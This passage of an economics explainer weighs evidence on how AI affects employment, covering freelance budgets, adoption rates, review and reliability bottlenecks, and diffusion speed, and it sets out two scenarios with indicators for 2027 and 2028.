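*Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI and Upwork released on November 10, 2026, is more positive. It describes larger budgets for AI-related projects and new combinations of skills. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours,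 so the projects pay more mainly because they involve more work. The OpenAI and Upwork study compares only projects that clients posted, so it doesn't measure how much work translators, for example, have lost because clients now use ChatGPT instead.

### Why can AI do the work without taking the job?

Most firms have adopted AI, but their staff don't use it very much. In the October version of the executive survey, 78% of firms used AI. In the earlier version, executives who used it regularly averaged only 1.5 hours a week. *Position* (Lee, 2026) lists many things that determine whether firms make real use of a capability, including cost, access to data, rules about its use, managers' beliefs and whether workers accept it. For example, a law firm with an excellent AI might be unable to use it on case files until its clients agree.

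**Remaining human tasks.** Programming shows what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the steps in making a release follow one another and AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of 2.8. Releases will rise by 30% if coding originally took 36% of the time:

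1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

With these numbers, even an AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. To go further, AI must take over some of those steps as well. (The calculation uses the largest gain in coding, so the true share of time could be different.)

Review is one of the slow steps. In a survey by the consulting firm Bain that Rike and Buchanan cite, developers with AI finished about 21% more tasks, but reviewing the work took about 91% longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests the extra code was no worse than before. But some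 developers will split one change into two to meet an output target, so the doubling may overstate how much more work they did.

A firm that can make 30% more releases with the same staff could also make the same number with 23% fewer people. It would probably keep its reviewers and hire fewer junior engineers. Bain's figures are consistent with this, since junior engineers have gone from a third of teams to less than a fifth.

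**Reliability.** Tawil explains that when mistakes are expensive, an AI that is right 99% of the time may still need someone to check everything it does, because nobody knows in advance where the other 1% will be. In a survey of 6,000 people who work mainly on computers, workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week checking AI's output, fixing it and giving it background information. And 69% of AI users admitted passing on AI work without fully reviewing it, so some of today's savings may come with errors that nobody has found yet.

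**Reorganisation** takes longer than buying software. If AI drafts every contract in a legal department, the lawyers who approve them become the bottleneck, and the department has to change who does what before it saves much money. According to Lee, AI can quickly save time on single tasks, but redesigning an organisation and retraining its staff take much longer. Managers also have little reason to start a painful reorganisation around one model if they expect a much better one in six months.

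**Law and customers' preferences** protect some jobs regardless of how good AI becomes. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives three reasons why people may remain essential in a job that AI could mostly do: customers want a human, an institution needs someone to hold accountable, or the work requires physical presence. OpenAI classifies 46% of US jobs as unlikely to change much and 18% as at high risk of automation in the short term. It concludes that most jobs will change rather than disappear. Still, 18% of about 150 million jobs is 27 million.

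**Rising demand** can save jobs even where AI does much of the work. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each insurance claim by 30%. The insurer would need 43% more claims to keep all its staff busy, but cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents. Demand for software can grow as prices fall, because many small businesses want programs they can't afford today. The same improvement in AI could therefore cut employment in insurance and raise it in software, at least until AI can do nearly everything a programmer does.

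Better AI would weaken some of these obstacles. More reliable models need less checking, and an AI that can test and deploy software would relieve the bottleneck after coding. But better models won't by themselves change licensing laws or make families want a machine to care for an elderly relative. Forecasters who treat all the obstacles as permanent are probably predicting job losses among insurance clerks too late. Nurses will probably keep their jobs longer than predicted by forecasters who expect better AI to remove every obstacle.

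### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Factories had to install new motors and rearrange their machines before electricity made them much more productive. But companies get AI over the internet, and once a company has connected an AI agent to its documents and software, it can switch to a better model with little new equipment. Later improvements should therefore spread faster than the first ones did.

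AI is also cheap, and its price is falling fast. US firms in the executive survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, a few percent of a typical office salary. Tawil notes that top lawyers often charge clients more than $1,000 an hour. At such rates, saving even a modest amount of time pays for a lot of AI.

Agents may reduce the need for reorganisation too. Earlier office software performed one function, and people had to adapt their work to it. An agent can read the same emails, open the same spreadsheets and follow the same instructions as an employee. If it were reliable enough, a company could give it a login and use it to fill a vacant position without reorganising the rest of the department.

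New companies don't have to reorganise. They can start with few staff and many AI agents, and take business from larger rivals that are slow to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people, and more senior ones. Their payroll data include few firms with under ten employees, so this shift might not show up in them until larger firms begin to shrink.

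There is strong evidence that access to AI has spread quickly, but weaker evidence that its effects have. Software companies adopted AI early, face few licensing rules and employ people who understand the technology, but their releases rose by only 30%. Technology executives in Bain's survey expected productivity to rise 95% within two years, but reported gains of 20–27% so far. Gains are harder to find outside technology. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index.

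Adoption will also be slower in some countries than in others. According to World Bank figures that Orrell cites, about 23% of registered firms in India use AI, against 43% in the United States. (The US figure is far below the 78% in the executive survey, which covers different firms and asks different questions.) The bank thinks shortages of skills, electricity and broadband may hold adoption back. So a forecast for American offices may be a poor guide to jobs elsewhere, even if the same AI is available there.

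### Two readings of quiet data

Economists can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same calm labour market. One is that AI's effects will stay small, because the obstacles are strong and displaced workers find other jobs. The other is that the steep rise in these effects hasn't begun, because AI that can work alone for hours is less than two years old and firms have only started to use it. The two conclusions imply different outcomes for 2027 and 2028, assuming the steep rise begins in 2027.

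| Measure | Latest figure | If effects stay small | If the steep part begins in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 19%, widening by about four points a year | At most about 23% in mid-2027 and 28% in mid-2028 | Widens much faster in 2027 and spreads to workers over 30 in 2028 |
| Layoffs and departures in exposed jobs | Lower than in 2022 | No unusual rise in either year | Rise relative to other jobs, mostly in 2028 |
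| Employment effect that executives report | About zero over three years | A fall of less than 1% by the end of 2028 | A small fall in 2027 and several percent in 2028 |
| Software releases | Up 30%, while coding is up by as much as 180% | Stay far behind the growth in coding | Start to catch up in 2027 |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | Follows the ordinary business cycle | Little change in 2027, then a rise among office workers |

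These thresholds are rough extrapolations, but they would be hard to reinterpret afterwards. On either reading, overall unemployment may stay near its present level throughout 2027. The scenarios in the model by Anthropic's economists also diverge mainly after 2027, partly because the diffusion term starts so low.

Job cuts that companies attribute to AI started from a low base, so they could grow quickly and still leave unemployment below 5% at the end of 2028. They were 2.2 times as high in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025. If they rose 2.2-fold again in each of the next two years, they would reach about 270,000 in 2027 and 590,000 in 2028. Together that is about 0.5% of US jobs, and many of those people would quickly find work. October's very low count is a reason to doubt that the trend is so regular.

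The next two years should be much more informative than the last two about whether AI's effects on jobs will stay small. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the effects will stay small and that the steep part is still to come. They give a labour market as calm as that of 2026 a 95% chance in the first case and an 85% chance in the second. Seeing that calm raises their probability of small effects only from 50% to 53%. If they give continued calm through 2028 a 90% chance in the first case and a 30% chance in the second, seeing it would raise that probability from 53% to 77%.

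Someone can always defend the second reading by moving the steep part to 2030. That date might be right, but a theory that allows any start date predicts nothing about 2027 and 2028, so data showing little job loss doesn't support it.

### What low unemployment can and can't rule out

An unemployment rate of 4% can't disprove a forecast that AI will match people at office work by 2028. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while the unemployment rate depends on how employers used the AI they had several months ago. Even an AI that could do every office job wouldn't change the rate on the day it was released. Displaced workers who take worse jobs or stop looking for work also aren't counted as unemployed.

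Employment data do refute some claims, though, including the prediction that AI would cause mass unemployment by the end of 2026. They also limit how many jobs AI can have displaced already, so each year without large losses makes a forecast of enormous losses by a fixed date harder to meet. If half of entry-level office jobs are to disappear by January 2031, most of that loss has to happen in the time that remains.

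Fast progress in AI doesn't confirm a date for job losses either. AI's time horizon grew many times over in 2025 and early 2026, but ADP's records up to June 2026 show no comparable change in employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs. A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would be able to do a paralegal's work would still have to estimate how soon law firms would trust it, whether cheaper legal work would bring in more clients, and where the paralegals would go.

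A rise in unemployment in 2027 wouldn't show whether AI is causing job losses either. Berger expects that higher interest rates could slow or reverse the labour market's recovery later that year. If data centre building stopped, as in the Fed's disappointing scenario, many of the 319,000 extra construction jobs could also end. AI would be a more convincing explanation if office workers in jobs highly exposed to AI lost work while builders and nurses kept theirs, and if the firms that cut staff still produced as much as before.
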